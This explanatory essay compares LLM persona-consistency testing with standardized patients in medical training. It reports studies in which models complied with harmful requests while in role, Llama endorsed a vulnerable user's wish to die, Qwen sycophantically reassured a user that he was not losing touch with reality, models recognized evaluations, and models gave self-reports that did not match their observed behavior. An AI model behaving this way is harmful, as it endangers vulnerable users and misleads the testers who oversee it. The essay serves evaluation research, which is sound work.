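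The same effect can bring a model out of an assigned role. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helps people with insider trading and answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's position returned to the assistant's usual range, and in half of the repeated runs it refused the next harmful request, which was for help with a fake passport.

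That is a single case, but it matters for testing simulated patients. A candidate who asks the hairdresser how barrier creams work might lead the model to slip back toward answering as an assistant. A tester's probe could do the same if it sounds like a request for information, causing the slip it is supposed to detect.

### Limiting the movement

The researchers also tried to keep models from moving too far from the assistant, by a method they call activation capping. They chose a minimum position, τ, and corrected any activation that fell below it:

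new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 5. An activation of (3, 4) has a position of 3 along the axis, which is 2 below the minimum, so the formula changes it to (5, 4). An activation of (7, 4) is already above the minimum and stays the same. The second number never changes because the formula moves activations only along the axis.

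Researchers tested capping in Qwen and Llama with prompts that assign the model a role likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. The researchers tried many settings and reported the best, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

They also replayed conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. Without the cap, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, and Qwen promised another user exclusive companionship. With the cap, both models suggested contact with other people.

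This cap would work in the wrong direction for the hairdresser, because it keeps the model near the assistant, the character she should stay away from. A small change to the formula would set a maximum position instead of a minimum, but the researchers did not test whether that would keep a simulated patient in role.

### Why positions need checking against behavior

A trainer can judge an SP only by what she says and does. A tester can measure a model's position at every reply, without interrupting the conversation or hiring a rater. This measurement may also give some warning of later behavior. When the researchers gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, its position in the first turn predicted how often it would comply. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation.

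Much of the remaining variation in harmful replies depended on which role the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The axis measures distance from the assistant, and many different characters can be equally far away. A model playing a hairdresser would probably have almost the same position on the axis whether it said her friend's steroid cream was working or, correctly, that it hadn't helped.

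A tester should therefore score transcripts against the blueprint first, then check whether positions predict those scores for this role and this model. If they do, the tester can use the positions to pick out conversations for a person to read. The method requires access to a model's activations, which outside testers don't have for most leading commercial models. None of the three models in the study was among the most capable available.

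### Asking the performer how it went

A trainer can ask an SP how an encounter went. In *The social and behavioral influences (SBI) study*, the actors who play the cancer patient talk to a trainer after each visit about any difficulty they had portraying the role. The trainer can then learn of causes that don't show in a recording. For example, the actor may have lost his place when a nurse came in. These conversations can't replace the trainers' scoring of the recordings, because performers are poor judges of their own encounters.

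A tester can question a model too, but its answers may be a poor guide to its behavior. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play a worker with ADHD describing a typical workday. The prompt described the symptoms as high, moderate or low in intensity, or left them out. After 6, 12 and 18 turns, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three LLM judges that had not seen the prompt rated the conversation using the observer's version. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

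| Persona | Model's own answers, turn 6 and turn 18 | Judges' ratings, turn 6 and turn 18 |
|---|---|---|
| High intensity | 28.2, 28.4 | 17.5, 14.0 |
| Moderate intensity | 16.8, 16.8 | 13.2, 10.8 |
| Low intensity | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| No description | 14.9, 15.3 | 1.4, 1.8 |

The models described themselves the same way on the questionnaire throughout, while their symptoms became less visible in conversation. A likely reason is that the persona was still in the prompt when they filled in the questionnaire. This was rather like asking an SP to read from her script, which she could do perfectly even after a poor performance.

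The clearest warning is in the last row, where models with no ADHD in their prompt reported nearly as many symptoms as those with moderate ADHD, although the judges saw hardly any in the first group. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, found the same with five models playing students. Models told only that they were students averaged 18.2 on the questionnaire, against 18.0 for those with moderate ADHD. The judges gave them 4.4 and 16.6, respectively.

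This later study also tested why the visible symptoms decline. In half of the conversations, the student chatted freely with a friend about the school day. In the other half, the student answered fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework, with one topic in each third of the conversation. The judges rated each third separately. For students with high-intensity ADHD, the score fell by 4.0 points in free conversation and by only 0.1 with fixed questions.

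Much of the decline may therefore have occurred because free conversation gave the student fewer reasons to mention his symptoms, as may also have happened in the experiment by Leins and colleagues. The fixed questions might also have brought back symptoms that the student would otherwise have stopped showing, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish these explanations with their design. Either way, a teacher practicing with the student would see fewer symptoms, and the questionnaire wouldn't detect the drop.

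The judges are another source of uncertainty. Their ratings matched those of five psychologists very closely on 20 written accounts of a workday, but nobody made the same check on the later parts of conversations. In the first study, the judges' agreement with each other fell from an ICC of 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

In the hairdresser's case, a question like "How do you feel about your hands?" resembles a questionnaire item, and the model can answer it from the blueprint. A better probe would give her a reason to be embarrassed without naming the feeling. For example, the candidate could ask to look at her hands under a bright lamp near the start and again near the end.

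### Patients who visit unannounced

Researchers send SPs into clinics unannounced to find out what doctors do on an ordinary day. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) describes such visits to 22 primary care practices in New Jersey. The 59 participating doctors and nurse practitioners knew that four SPs would visit within 18 months, but not when. One staff member at each practice arranged the appointments without telling the clinicians, and the SPs secretly recorded the visits.

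After each visit, the researchers emailed the clinician to reveal that the patient was a standardized patient (SP) and ask whether the clinician had believed the patient was real. Clinicians said they had suspected an SP in 19 of the 217 visits and had believed the patient was real in 73. They didn't reply about the other 125. The detection rate is therefore 9% of all visits, or 21% of those with a reply. Clinicians who had suspected an SP did not perform measurably differently from the others.

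Other doctors have performed better when they realized the patient was an SP. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (2004), Kahan, Liu and colleagues sent two SPs playing patients with drinking problems to each of 56 doctors in training. The doctors detected the SP in 45 of 104 visits (43%) and scored substantially higher in those visits. The same doctor also did better with a detected SP than with an undetected one, so the difference doesn't come only from sharper doctors being better at both detecting SPs and handling the visit. One giveaway was that the SP didn't act like a drinker.

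Announcing the SP may make an even larger difference. *Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) combined two studies that used the same actors and cases. The odds of planning appropriate care were less than half as high for experienced internists who saw unannounced SPs as for final-year medical students who knew they were seeing SPs. The internists were also at work in their own practices, so time pressure and other patients may explain part of the gap.

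These studies are hard to compare because researchers measure detection differently. In the SBI study, researchers asked doctors about detection roughly two months after the second visit. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, reports a detection rate of 0 because no doctor voiced suspicion, though doctors may keep their doubts private. Of the 128 articles covered in *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025), 48 give no information about detection.

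Schwartz and Peskin's team also asked only about visits by SPs. A doctor who expects four SPs may suspect some real patients as well. If doctors also suspected 9% of their real patients, a 9% detection rate would mean they couldn't tell SPs from real patients.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model whose own character is being tested is in the same position as the doctor being assessed. If it behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, the results will be too favorable. This matters less when the model plays a patient, because a human standardized patient in an OSCE also knows it is an exam.

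Models can often recognize tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, at 0.83. This means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Models released since then may do better.

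A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and noticing a test doesn't necessarily change behavior, as the New Jersey study suggests. A tester can measure the effect directly by running the same conversation in two versions, one with typical signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy scenario, and one with the untidy details of a real request. If the assistant stays in character better in the version that looks like a test, its scores on ordinary tests probably overstate how consistent it is in real use.

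Researchers who send out unannounced SPs work hard to remove such signs. In the SBI study, doctors receive mock medical records about a week before the visit. Doctors who check the contact details find convincing websites and phone menus that end in voicemail. For a model, the equivalent would be to build tests from real users' messages and fill its working folders with plausible files.

Testers should also report how often the model identifies a test as a test, and how often it mistakes a real conversation for one. They should use a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model whether it is being tested, because the question could make it more likely to treat the conversation as a test. A low rate of identified tests is only weak reassurance, since the model's answers are another form of self-report.

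### Adaptation and drift

Unlike a standardized patient in an exam, an assistant has to suit many different users, so some changes in its behavior are part of its job. If a user says she has two minutes before a meeting, the assistant should give shorter answers. It should also sometimes leave a role, such as when a user who has been chatting with a fictional character says he wants to die.

Standardized patients have limits of this kind too, but trainers set them beforehand. The actors in the SBI study cooperate with everything in the visit except invasive procedures, X-rays and similar scans, and any medicine offered on the spot, so an actor who refuses a blood test is still following his role.

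The same principle can separate warranted adaptation from drift. A change in the portrayal is warranted if something in the conversation calls for it and the persona specification, including its safety rules, provides for it. A change without that basis counts as drift if it continues in one direction. The table applies this to an assistant.

| What happens in the conversation | What changes | Verdict |
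|---|---|---|
| The user is in a hurry | The assistant gives shorter answers | Warranted, if its other standards stay the same |
| The user keeps repeating a false claim | The assistant comes round to it | Drift, because the user has given no new reason |
| The user says he wants to die | The model drops its fictional character and responds as itself | Warranted by its safety rules |

Tone is often harder to judge than these examples suggest, but when an assistant's tone changes, a tester can rerun the conversation without the supposed reason. If the answers get shorter even when the user has plenty of time and no meeting to get to, the meeting was not the cause. The change should also end when its reason does, so an assistant that stays curt after the meeting is canceled has drifted.

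Some variation is part of the role. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that people with mild ADHD don't show symptoms equally in every situation, so a simulated student whose symptoms never varied would be unrealistic. A specification can allow for this by defining when the symptoms should appear, for example in long lectures but not during sports.

### The case for counting every change

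A stricter view is that any change nobody requested should count against the model. One argument for this rule is that it leaves people less room to justify changes afterwards. A developer whose assistant has become more flattering could call it responsive, and could justify almost any change if the specification requires sensitivity to the user's needs.

A conversation in the Assistant Axis study supports this view. A user told Qwen that he could feel something more than pattern matching in its replies. Qwen was cautious at first but conceded a little more each time he pushed back. When he later mentioned that his family was worried, Qwen assured him that he was not losing touch with reality. Each reply responded to what the user had just said, so a lenient rater judging one reply at a time could have passed them all as adaptation. Comparing the last reply with the first would have revealed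 the change.

The strict rule produces the wrong score when safety requires a model to break character. A model that dropped its character to help a suicidal user would lose marks, while one that stayed in character would get full marks. A developer who trained a model on that score would be teaching it to stay in character even when a user's safety depends on breaking it.

Both views can be useful if the tester counts changes separately from deciding which ones are allowed. Before running any conversations, the tester writes down which changes the specification allows. One rater then records every change in the portrayal, and another marks those that the written rules allow. If there are 30 changes in 100 conversations and the rules allow 22, the tester reports both the total of 30 and the 8 that the rules don't allow. Readers who think the rules are too generous can judge the 22 for themselves.
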